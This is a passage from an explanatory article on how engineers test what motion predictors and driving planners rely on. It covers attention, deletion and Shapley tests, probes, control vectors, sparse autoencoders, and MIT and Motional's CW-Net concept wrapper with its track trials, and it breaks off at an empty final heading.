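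Deletion can also create a scene unlike any in the planner's training data. For example, deleting the first car in a queue leaves the others waiting behind nothing. Gerstenecker and colleagues showed that PlanT 2.0 can behave badly in unfamiliar situations. When they placed the ego vehicle less than 6 metres from a parked vehicle that was about to pull out, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have hit it. The training data contained no vehicle that pulled out so late. In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) found that deleting a truck in one case made another driving model slow down for no good reason. When such a deletion changes the output, the cause may be the unfamiliar scene rather than the missing object.

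When an object is deleted from a camera image, the background that replaces it must also look real. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used an image generator to paint a plausible background over one object at a time in 210 street scenes. They then compared the paths that the driving model Alpamayo 1 predicted with and without the object. Because the model's output is partly random, they ran every test with three random seeds. Only 5.7 per cent of the objects kept the same rank for influence in all three runs, and 39.7 per cent of those in the top three stayed there, so a ranking from a single run would have been very unreliable. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object, but the rankings might also vary because each run sampled too few paths.

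The 80,000-scene study also tested only one planner, in simulation and with perfect knowledge of where every object was. PlanT 2.0 learned to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that sets its speed mainly by the object ahead, and Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this is why PlanT 2.0's attention favours that object. A predictor trained on human driving might distribute its attention differently, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to other models. The more general finding, that high attention often does not indicate actual influence on the output, is better supported, because Kim and Canny, and Zhu and colleagues, found much the same with different networks and real images.

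### Why PlanT's earlier score was so high

In the 2022 test by Renz and colleagues, a rule-based expert drove while seeing only the vehicle to which the original PlanT gave the most attention, and it kept about 97 per cent of its normal score. This is consistent with the newer result because the score depended on what the expert needed to see, regardless of what had influenced PlanT's own output. False alarms also did not lower the score. If attention picked a harmless car on an empty stretch of road, the expert saw that the car was harmless and drove on. The removal test counts the same choice as an error.

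The test also could not penalise attention for missing a second vehicle, because the expert brakes for only one vehicle at a time. In the removal test, too, attention does best when only one object matters.

Gupta and colleagues compared PlanT's attention with human judgement instead. At least five people viewed each of 409 simulated driving clips and marked the vehicles and pedestrians that a driver should watch. A ranking scores 1 if it puts all the marked objects first. Ranking objects by PlanT's attention scored 0.572, while ranking them by distance from the ego vehicle scored 0.630. In the 2022 test, distance had done far worse than attention.

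In another driving model, ranking objects by how much their removal changed the plan scored only 0.466 against the human labels. People also marked objects that might become dangerous later, so the low score doesn't mean the removal test failed. A car that has stopped to give way may look important to a person but have no effect on the plan. Agreement with people measures whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful requires testing the model itself.

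### Checking attention in another model

An engineer can run a similar test on any predictor or planner that takes a list of objects.

1. Besides fixing the output and the attention method in advance, decide how large a change in speed or path matters in practice.
2. Run each unchanged scene many times with the objects in different orders and, if the model uses chance, with different random seeds. Take the 99th percentile of the changes as the noise floor. If it is larger than the change that matters, average every later result over several runs and measure the floor again for those averages.
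3. Delete each object in turn and record the changes in speed and path separately, including whether the car sped up or slowed down. A scene with 20 objects needs 21 runs before any averaging.
4. Add each object alone to an empty road, and delete objects in pairs where two might have the same effect. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, so start with those closest to the planned path.
5. Move some objects as well as deleting them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a set of roadworks into the opposite lane, PlanT 2.0 still swerved as if they were in its own. When they took away the cones and left the warning sign, it did not react at all.
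6. Choose β on one set of scenes, then report recall and precision at that same β on another set. Give separate figures for straight roads, junctions, and scenes with two or more relevant objects.
7. Score two simple rules on the same scenes, "the nearest object" and "the object directly ahead". If attention does no better than these, the weights add nothing useful.
8. If training is cheap, train several copies of the model from different random seeds. PlanT 2.0 takes about six hours on two graphics cards. If the copies drive alike but their attention ranks different objects first, a ranking from any one of them is a poor guide to why the car slowed.

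Attention may pass this test on some roads and fail it on others. An engineer can then rely on attention where it passed and, everywhere else, delete objects from the model's input to see whether the prediction changes. Deleting only the objects with the most attention would save time, but at the junction the engineer might then test the lead car and never the cyclist.

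## Measuring how each road user changes a prediction

Deleting an object from a predictor's input shows how much the forecast changes, but not whether the object made it more or less accurate. For example, reacting to a parked car at a junction might make a forecast less accurate. Researchers therefore compare forecasts with what actually happened. When several road users affect a forecast together, researchers also need a way to divide the effect on accuracy among them.

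### Deleting road users who shouldn't matter

Many later studies rely on the CausalAgents benchmark, which Roelofs and colleagues built at Google and Waymo. Labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if at least one of them marked it. On average, 13 per cent of the agents in a scene were causal. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than vehicles or pedestrians, perhaps because many vehicles are parked and many pedestrians are on the pavement.

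The researchers then deleted all the non-causal agents and reran three kinds of predictor. If the labels are right, the driver would have taken the same path without those agents, so a good predictor should give nearly the same forecast. Instead, minADE changed by 25 to 38 per cent.

That figure is the average size of the change in error across scenes, whether the error rose or fell, divided by the normal error. If deletion makes the forecast 0.2 metres worse in one scene and 0.2 metres better in another, the average error stays the same but the average change is 0.2 metres. The average error itself rose by only about 2 to 8 per cent. With one predictor, MultiPath++, deleting the non-causal agents improved the forecast in 43 per cent of scenes.

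Most forecasts hardly changed, but a few changed by several metres. In one scene, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. In another, an overtrained model slowed the ego vehicle although the road had become emptier. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that models sometimes use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though they also receive a map.

The number of agents deleted also matters, because removing 87 per cent of them can leave a scene unlike those in the training data. Deleting only as many non-causal agents as there were causal ones shifted the error by 8 to 16 per cent, compared with 26 to 42 per cent for deleting the causal agents. The models therefore did respond more to the agents that people considered important.

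*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan and colleagues, 2023) raised two objections to the benchmark. First, the labels leave out indirect influence. In a queue of five cars, for example, labellers were instructed to mark only the car directly ahead, although braking by the first car could eventually stop the ego vehicle. Second, the benchmark deletes agents as a group, but labellers judged them one by one and so may have missed joint causes.

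Rahimi and colleagues tested this with simulated pedestrians, because a simulator can replay a scene with one pedestrian removed. They called a neighbour "non-causal" if removing it alone had little effect on the pedestrian being studied. Removing more than two of these neighbours together often changed that pedestrian's behaviour. Six prediction models were fairly insensitive to the removal of a single non-causal neighbour, and their main weakness was underestimating real influences, especially indirect ones. Simulated pedestrians follow simple rules, so this result is a better argument against deleting neighbours in groups than evidence about how predictors handle real traffic.

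Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, used the same labels in a harder test. They trained four predictors on scenes with fewer background agents, then tested them on the busiest 15 per cent of scenes with the background agents deleted. The average minADE rose by 23 to 35 per cent. It also rose by 6 per cent for a simple model that received only the ego vehicle's past movement, which deletion could not affect, so some of the increase must come from the busy scenes being harder to predict.

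### Shapley values

CausalAgents measures the effect of a whole group. To get a figure for each agent, researchers use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the road users, and the amount to divide is the change they make to the prediction error. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

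$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents, $S$ is any group that leaves out agent $i$, $|S|$ is the size of that group, and $v(S)$ is the error when the model receives only the agents in $S$. The bracket is the change in error when agent $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders of the agents in which exactly the members of $S$ come before agent $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in error from adding agent $i$, taken over every order in which the agents can be added one at a time.

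Suppose a researcher uses a predictor to forecast the ego vehicle's path at the invented junction for every combination of the other three road users.

| Road users in the input | minADE (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Lead car | 2.0 |
| Cyclist | 0.8 |
| Parked car | 2.2 |
| Lead car and cyclist | 0.8 |
| Lead car and parked car | 2.2 |
| Cyclist and parked car | 1.2 |
| All three | 1.2 |

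Three road users can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Change from lead car | Change from cyclist | Change from parked car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car, cyclist, parked car | 0 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Lead car, parked car, cyclist | 0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Cyclist, lead car, parked car | 0 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Cyclist, parked car, lead car | 0 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Parked car, lead car, cyclist | 0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
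| Parked car, cyclist, lead car | 0 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0** | **−1.1** | **+0.3** |

The values are in metres of error, so a negative value means that the road user reduces the error. The cyclist improves the prediction and the parked car makes it worse. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the error with all the road users and the error with none, so the three values here add up to 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8.

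Shapley values also account for joint causes, which removing one object at a time can miss. If either of two approaching vehicles is enough to reduce the error from 2 metres to 1, each has a Shapley value of −0.5, the average of a 1-metre reduction when it is added first and no change when it is added second.

The model may still use the lead car even though the car's value is 0. The car's presence could make a wrong path much more probable, which would change the negative log-likelihood but not minADE.

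### Do other road users help at all?

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied Shapley values to several predictors of that time. In each scene they measured the contribution of the neighbour that helped the prediction most, then averaged these contributions over the dataset. On three common datasets, including nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, the average was close to zero. A random agent inserted into the scene scored about the same as a real neighbour. One predictor, Trajectron++, had an average error of 0.49 on nuScenes with or without information about the neighbours.

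The same models did use neighbours in recordings of basketball games, where players constantly react to one another. Removing the neighbours from these recordings raised Trajectron++'s error by 36 per cent. Makansi and colleagues concluded that the models could learn interactions, but that the usual datasets were poor tests of this ability. They also warned that a value near zero doesn't show that a neighbour had no influence in the real world, because the model may have failed to learn that influence.

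Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, came to a different conclusion about five newer predictors. Some neighbours improved the predictions considerably, but others worsened them enough to cancel much of the benefit. The paper tested QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, and MTR, EDA and BeTop on Waymo's data. BeTop forecasts two interacting agents jointly.

They showed this with an insertion test, which starts with no neighbours and adds them in order from most helpful to most harmful. At the invented junction, adding the cyclist would cut the error from 2.0 metres to 0.8, adding the lead car would leave it at 0.8, and adding the parked car would raise it to 1.2. The curve for QEANet had the same U shape. The harmful neighbours had a much stronger effect on new scenes than on training scenes, which suggests that the model had learned some coincidences in its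 training data.

The table gives minADE in metres for three points on this curve. The two datasets use different scoring rules, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Dataset | No neighbours | Helpful neighbours only | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
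| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

Jost and colleagues' claim that the helpful and harmful contributions nearly cancel out fits the nuScenes models much better than the others. For QEANet, the helpful neighbours reduce the error by 0.155 metres and the rest add back 0.092, whereas for MTR the figures are 0.198 and 0.005. The method may partly explain the difference, because the MTR and EDA analysis left out scenes with more than 24 agents. The researchers also chose the helpful neighbours by negative log-likelihood, not minADE. Measured by negative log-likelihood, the harmful neighbours cancelled about two thirds of the benefit for QEANet and three quarters for LAformer.

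Hindsight also improves the figures in the "helpful only" column, because the researchers picked those neighbours after seeing what happened. Suppose a cyclist makes the model forecast that a driver will yield, as most drivers would, but this driver speeds up and passes in front. The cyclist then counts as harmful, although the model was right to take her into account. No predictor could reach those figures by learning which neighbours to ignore, since it would need to know the future.

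Makansi and colleagues scored the single most helpful neighbour in each scene, so cancellation can't explain why they found so little influence from neighbours. A likelier explanation is that the newer models make more use of neighbours. But the two studies tested different models, so comparing them can't show which design change was responsible.

### The same design, trained twice

For an engineer, the more troubling result from Jost and colleagues is that retraining a model can change which neighbours help its predictions. They ran one trained QEANet model with five random seeds, and largely the same neighbours helped each time. They then trained the same design five times from different random starting values, and the five models disagreed about as much as they would have by chance. With a 50 per cent chance of each neighbour helping in each model, all five would agree on only about 6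 per cent of neighbours.

This comparison uses only the sign of each Shapley value, so a distant parked car with a value of −0.001 in one model and +0.001 in another counts as a disagreement, although it barely affects either model's predictions. Some of the apparent randomness may therefore come from agents with almost no effect. But MTR's results also matched the human labels poorly. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to help its predictions, and non-causal agents were no more or less likely than chance to do so.

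An explanation such as "the parked car made this forecast worse" may therefore apply to one trained copy of a model but not the next. A company that retrains its predictor every month would have to repeat the analysis each time.

### Teaching a model to ignore neighbours

A simple remedy is to delete some agents at random during training. When Roelofs and colleagues did this with stationary agents, the error of one version of MultiPath++ fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, and its shift under deletion fell from 25 to 22 per cent. Developers can also limit the number of neighbours. In tests on basketball data, *SRA* (2026) found that five neighbours were generally enough and that ten brought no benefit. With one model, ten almost doubled the error at the end of the path.

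*Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents a predictor called CRiTIC that selects which neighbours to use in each scene. A separate network gives every pair of agents a gate between 0 and 1, according to how likely one is to influence the other. The predictor then multiplies each attention weight by its gate. In the earlier junction example, gates of 0 for the lead car, 1 for the cyclist and 0 for the parked car would change the attention weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0, 0.245 and 0.

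During training, random noise replaces the blocked information, so relying on it doesn't improve the prediction. A penalty for open gates forces the network to limit how many it leaves open. The method needs no human labels, and an engineer can make the gates stricter or looser after training.

When CRiTIC kept only 4 per cent of the possible connections, deleting the non-causal agents shifted its minADE by 9.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for MTR, the model on which it is based. But MTR was more accurate both before the deletion, with an error of 0.339 metres against CRiTIC's 0.389, and after it, with 0.360 against 0.399. When CRiTIC kept 20 per cent of the connections, its error was 0.362 metres and the shift was 16 per cent. On Waymo's standard test, which also covers agents other than the ego vehicle, the two models were about equally accurate.

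Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model ignoring every neighbour would get a perfect score for robustness. Such a model would not avoid a cyclist in its path. The gates match the human labels only moderately well, with a score of 0.373, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get roughly 0.13.

Jost and colleagues tried an information bottleneck, which limits how much the model can keep about its neighbours. Training minimises

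$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T \mid X_{\text{own}}) + \beta\, I(X_{\text{others}};T \mid X_{\text{own}})$$

where $Y$ is the agent's future path, $X_{\text{own}}$ is its own past, $X_{\text{others}}$ is the information about its neighbours, and $T$ is the compressed version that the model keeps. The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the path beyond what the agent's own past already shows. The second charges for everything the model keeps, at a price set by $\beta$. Information about the cyclist should be worth the price, and information about the parked car should not.

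The bottleneck slightly improved three of the five models. On the standard tests, minADE fell from 1.053 to 1.042 metres for QEANet, from 0.673 to 0.664 for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA. It rose from 0.988 to 1.018 for BeTop and from 0.948 to 0.985 for LAformer, although LAformer's negative log-likelihood improved and the model became much less sensitive to noise in its input.

QEANet improved about as much when it received no neighbours, so its gain can't come from better selection among them. In MTR, agreement between training runs remained low, and causal agents were no more likely to improve the prediction than before, though those that improved it in every run now did so by more.

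The bottleneck also made MTR and EDA less sensitive to the deletion of causal agents, which Jost and colleagues count as an improvement. That is debatable, because a forecast should change a lot when a cyclist who matters is deleted from the scene.

### Is a sparser model easier to explain?

A model that uses three neighbours seems easier to explain than one that uses thirty, but the evidence is mixed, partly because studies differ in what they make sparse.

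In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested text classifiers in which they replaced the softmax with a function that can set attention weights to exactly zero. Sparser attention did not make the output depend on fewer words, and the weights agreed less well with other measures of each word's importance. They suggest that the networks spread information about each word over more of their internal tokens. If so, a zero weight on the token labelled "lead car" in a motion predictor would be little evidence of whether the lead car mattered.

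Results are better when training makes the whole flow of information sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both got the sums right, but the ordinary one spread its attention widely, while the sparse one attended first to the two digits it had to add and then to the carried 1, if there was one. In traffic scenes, *SPARTAN* (2024) found that a sparse model attended mainly to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, largely matching human labels, while an ordinary transformer attended to many irrelevant vehicles. That makes the sparse model's attention more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful.

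CRiTIC's gates come closer to a faithful explanation because the model encodes each agent separately before applying them. If the lead car's gate is closed, its information can't pass directly to the ego vehicle, but the lead car could still affect the forecast indirectly in two ways. Its information could pass to the cyclist's token in one layer and to the ego vehicle in the next, if both of those gates are open. The lead car could also change the cyclist's gate, because the network that sets the gates receives information about every agent. To rule out the lead car's influence, an engineer would still have to delete the car and run the whole model again.

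Sparsity may help people less than it helps engineers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that gave identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. Participants anticipated the predictions better when the model was visible and had few inputs. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

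### What the measurements need

A Shapley value based on minADE or negative log-likelihood requires the true future path, so no one can calculate it until the drive is over. Engineers who review recordings have that path, but if they only want to know why the model forecast braking, they can use part of the forecast as $v(S)$, such as the predicted speed after three seconds. The calculation then doesn't need the true path, but it only shows which agents changed the forecast, not which ones improved it.

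The exact calculation also needs a run for every combination of agents, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ agents. The junction needs 8 runs. A scene with 24 agents needs 16,777,216, which would take almost two days at a hundredth of a second each. Researchers therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders. With 200 orders, the same scene would need at most 4,800 runs, though small values may be indistinguishable from sampling error.

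Many of these combinations are strange scenes. The formula gives the same total weight to each group size, so an almost empty junction counts as much as an almost full one, even if empty junctions were rare in the training data. On the basketball data, Makansi and colleagues also tried replacing a player with a random one from another game instead of deleting him. This led to the same conclusions, but that may not hold for every driving model.

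Human labels avoid the strange scenes but depend on opinion. Roelofs and colleagues call causality "an inherently subjective label" and told labellers to include an agent if they were in doubt. Of the agents labelled causal, 24 per cent were picked by only one of the five labellers. The labels also describe what would influence a human driver rather than what influenced the model.

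## Explaining a driving model through concepts people can name

Deleting a cyclist from a predictor's input can show that she affected the forecast, but not what the model had computed about her. It may have represented a cyclist about to cross the lane, or only something small moving sideways. To find out, an engineer has to examine the numbers the model computes between input and output and match patterns in them to concepts people can name, such as "turning left" or "close to cyclist". Researchers either search a finished model for such patterns or build named concepts into the model so that it computes its decision from them.

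### Reading speed from a motion predictor

Taş and Wagner searched for patterns that people can name in Wayformer and two other motion predictors, RedMotion and HPTR. These models turn an agent's movement at each time step into a hidden state, a list of 128 numbers, none of which has an assigned meaning.

Recorded movement has no labels, so the researchers first sorted the tracks into classes. Speed could be high, moderate, low or backwards, and direction could be left, right, straight or stationary. For acceleration, they compared the distance an agent covered with the distance it would have covered at its starting speed. A car that starts at 8 metres per second would cover 8.8 metres in 1.1 seconds at that speed, so it counts as decelerating if it covers clearly less. They also labelled the type of agent.

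For each kind of label they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that gives every class $c$ a score

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w_c$ is a list of learned weights and $b_c$ is a learned number. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. The probes learned while the predictors were training, but had no influence on them. Because a probe can only weigh and add, it will be accurate only if the hidden state holds the information in a simple form.

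The speed probe for RedMotion was right 94.5 per cent of the time on Waymo's data. The predictor receives each agent's past speed as an input, and the probe reads the part of the network that encodes past movement, so the result shows only that speed can still be read a few layers later. It doesn't show that the rest of the model uses that information. A camera-based planner, for example, may well encode the colour of the car ahead in a form a probe can read, even if colour has no effect on the planned path.

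### Changing the forecast from inside

To test whether a model uses a feature, one can change it and see what happens to the output. Taş and Wagner did this with control vectors, which they made in four steps:

1. Collect hidden states from two opposite classes, such as low speed and high speed.
2. Subtract the low-speed states from the high-speed states, number by number.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the one direction that best captures these differences. This direction is the control vector $v$.
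4. While the predictor is running, replace each hidden state $h$ with $h + \tau v$, where $\tau$ sets the strength and sign of the change.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (1, 2) for a slow car and (4, 3) for a fast one. Subtracting the slow state from the fast one gives (3, 1). If the ego vehicle's state is (2, 2), adding $\tau = -0.5$ times this difference gives (0.5, 1.5), and the model should forecast a slower path.

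The real vectors worked in this way. In one scene at an intersection, the acceleration vector made the model forecast hard braking at $\tau = -20$ and a moderate speed-up at $\tau = 100$. In another, increasing the speed also changed the predicted route, but the route still followed the lanes, so the later layers were still fitting the forecast to the road.

The names of the vectors are more doubtful. Two vectors at an angle of 0 degrees point the same way, and at 90 degrees neither has any component along the other. The angle between the speed and acceleration vectors was 11.5 degrees, and the angle between acceleration and the vector from "pedestrian" to "vehicle" was only 6.8. Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles generally move faster than pedestrians. But it means that adding the acceleration vector shifts the model's internal state in almost the same direction as adding the pedestrian-to-vehicle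 vector. An engineer who found that direction strongly active at the junction couldn't say whether it represented speed, acceleration or the difference between a pedestrian and a vehicle.

How well the method works also depends on the training data. When Taş and Wagner trained RedMotion on Argoverse 2 with tracks of the same length, the speed probe was only 75.3 per cent accurate, and the forecast speed no longer closely followed $\tau$. A straight line explained 28 per cent of the variation, compared with 97 per cent for the Waymo model. Poor probe accuracy is therefore a warning that a control vector may not control the feature it is named after, although the evidence comes from only two datasets.

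They also tried a practical use. They slowed the future movement in recorded scenes to about half speed, which raised RedMotion's minADE to 3.27 metres. Setting a speed vector to −50 brought it down to 1.17 metres without retraining. However, they knew in advance how much slower the traffic was. On a real road, someone would have to notice and measure the change before choosing the setting.

### Splitting the hidden state into features

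Probes and control vectors can only find what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few active features, and people look for names afterwards. In its standard form it computes

$$z = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

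Here $z$ lists the strength of each feature, and $\hat{h}$ is the network's attempt to rebuild the hidden state from them. The matrices $W$ and the lists $b$ are learned. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second charges for every active feature, in proportion to its strength, and $\lambda$ sets the price.

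An autoencoder trained on a two-number hidden state might learn three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the state (1.2, 1.6) from the first two features, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6 and a total penalty of 2.8. It could also use the third feature alone, with a strength of 2 and a penalty of 2. The lower penalty favors the second solution. If the third feature is active mainly when a vehicle is crossing ahead, "vehicle crossing" is a reasonable name for it. The example also shows that a model can store more features than there are numbers in its hidden state, which is why single numbers are so hard to interpret.

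Taş and Wagner used sparse autoencoders to refine their control vectors. They took the differences between opposite classes in $z$ instead of $h$, found the main direction there, and converted it back. In the best version, which had 128 features, a $\tau$ of −50 made the forecast about 50 per cent slower. The improvement was small: a straight line explained 98.4 per cent of the variation, up from 96.9. The autoencoder also did not separate the meanings, as the angle between the speed vector and the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector shrank from 10.9 degrees to 7.8.

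### A planner that was told where to turn

Two studies from 2026 applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end models, where such tools are needed more because there is no object list to inspect. For *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a compact planner to study. It receives one front camera image, four seconds of the car's own movement, and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The movement and the instruction set the starting value of a single token, which gathers information from the image through four transformer blocks. From the final token, the planner generates 50 candidate paths and chooses the one with the lowest predicted error.

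The researchers trained an autoencoder on that token and grouped the features that tended to be active in the same scenes. This produced four groups of 27 to 64 features each. One corresponded to left turns, one to right turns, and two to driving straight, either slowly or fast. The researchers then guessed the route instruction from the most active group and were right in 98.3 per cent of scenes.

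The instruction and the speed were both inputs to the planner, so the features had recovered information the model already had. The 98.3 per cent accuracy for the instruction also depends heavily on the mix of scenes. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. These average 98.3 only if between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes were straight, so guessing "straight" every time would have been right that often.

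Gagvani and colleagues measured how much the features depended on the camera. They ran 9,000 images through the planner, each with all three instructions and two different movement histories, and calculated how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image accounted for 14.3 per cent on its own and another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the instruction and the car's own movement. This test probably understates the camera's role on a normal drive, because it pairs every scene with every instruction, including instructions to turn left where there is no left turn. Even so, a feature that is active when the car slows down may mostly reflect that the car was already slowing.

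Some features did respond to the scene. The researchers used an image editor to turn green lights red without changing the other inputs. In one example, a few features shifted sharply and the chosen path changed from driving on to a full stop. The researchers then increased single features by hand and measured the effect on braking. If a feature rises when a red light appears, and the planner brakes because of that feature, increasing it should cause more braking. Across red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give about half. The correlation was 0.172, so either one explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A feature's response to a red light is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes this planner brake.

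They also trained an add-on that used the features to correct the planner's choice among its 50 paths. It cut the average error by 3.44 per cent, but an add-on that used the ordinary hidden state instead achieved four fifths of that reduction. All these tests used recorded drives, in which the scene does not react to the car.

### Switching off three features

The other study, *Driving the Wrong Way*, covers two planners, GTRS and iPad. Both score a set of candidate paths, and the researchers inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring stage. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, whose overall score combines measures such as avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and making progress. GTRS has a separate output for each of these measures, so one can see which features affect each part of the score.

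To name a feature, the researchers looked at the scenes where it was strongest and at heatmaps of the camera image. Feature 162 in GTRS was associated with yellow road markings at left turns, and features 170 and 191 with the car ahead at two different moments. Many features had no clear name. The researchers caution that heatmaps can mislead, because a feature may stand for the weather, the lighting or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image.

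A feature can be active without favouring the chosen action. In one scene, feature 162 was strongly active, which suggests that the model had detected a possible left turn, but the feature counted against the straight path that GTRS chose. An engineer who listed the most active features as the reasons for that path would have wrongly included the left-turn road markings.

The researchers then replaced features with their average values and measured how each output changed. The "car ahead" features affected the outputs for collisions and progress, as one would expect, but also the output for obeying traffic lights. A car close in front often means a junction or a red light, and GTRS had evidently learned to treat it as a sign of one. This is the same kind of shortcut, in a real model, as slowing at the invented junction because of the lead car. In iPad, deleting the rear camera image left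 the features unchanged, so that planner had apparently learned not to use it.

Finally, they set three features in GTRS to zero in every scene. The table gives the benchmark scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Measure | All features active | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions it would have caused | 0.918 | 0.972 |
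| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS without an autoencoder scored 0.524, so the gain over the original planner is about 0.07 rather than 0.10. The choice of autoencoder also affects the score, since a larger one with 1,024 features, none switched off, scored 0.552. Comparing the result with that of switching off three random features would show how much of the improvement is specific to these three. Part of the improvement also comes from more cautious driving, since the altered planner makes clearly less progress.

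The result explains less than one would expect from the scores. The researchers chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. They did not establish what any of the three represents. An engineer would know which features to switch off, but not what in the scene the planner had been reacting to, so could not easily predict when the same fault might return after retraining.

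### Making the decision pass through concepts

The alternative is to choose the names first. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the network, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

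Their starting point was an existing neural planner. Its final layer, the reward layer, scores the possible paths, and the car follows the best one. The researchers took out this layer and put two others in its place. The first is a concept classifier, with units such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The second is a new reward layer that scores the paths from the values of those units. The rest of the planner stayed frozen. If $h$ is what the frozen part computes, $c$ is the list of concept values and $r$ is the score, the change is

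$$h \rightarrow r \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad h \rightarrow c \rightarrow r$$

According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier learned from 130 million labelled examples, and the researchers also designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. While the car drives, a display can show the concept values next to the planned path.

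Xiong (2025) notes in *Intervening in Black Box* that concept layers often make image classifiers less accurate. In the preprint, however, most driving measures differed by less than 1 per cent between the planner with the wrapper and the same planner without it, and two errors fell by slightly more than 1 per cent with the wrapper. This comparison shows little about how good the planner was to begin with. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, calls the planner an earlier experimental version with notable gaps in a company article, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*.

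The concepts were much less accurate than the driving. In the preprint, their recall was 77 per cent but their precision was 23 per cent, so when a concept was on, its label was wrong about three times out of four. Such a figure looks worse than it is when the situations are rare. If a concept applies in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the classifier finds 77 of them, 258 false alarms among the remaining 9,900 scenes are enough to bring precision down to 23 per cent. But someone watching the display sees only the alarms, most of which would be false.

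### Three tests on a track

The preprint reports three tests with a real car on a private track. The test with parked cars used a parallel version of CW-Net, whose concept values do not feed into the decision. Like the auxiliary outputs of an end-to-end model, these values can't show why the car stopped, so this test can't support the claim that the concepts explain the car's decisions.

In another test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. When the researchers took the cone away, the car still stopped. This physical removal test ruled out the cone as the cause but did not reveal what had activated the stopped-vehicle unit. Tomov attributes the activation to the planner's past training data, which gives engineers a rough idea of where to look.

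In the most instructive test, the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist, and the driver assumed that it was stopping for the cyclist. But the value for "close to cyclist" stayed low. According to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system overrode them. The driver became more cautious after seeing the display.

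The low value was a useful warning, but it could mean either that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the concept unit was bad at recognising cyclists. The preprint gives the cyclist concept a precision of 0.00, so practically none of its alarms were correct. The researchers needed a separate analysis to find out about the missing input and the backup brake.

### Did the display help people predict the car?

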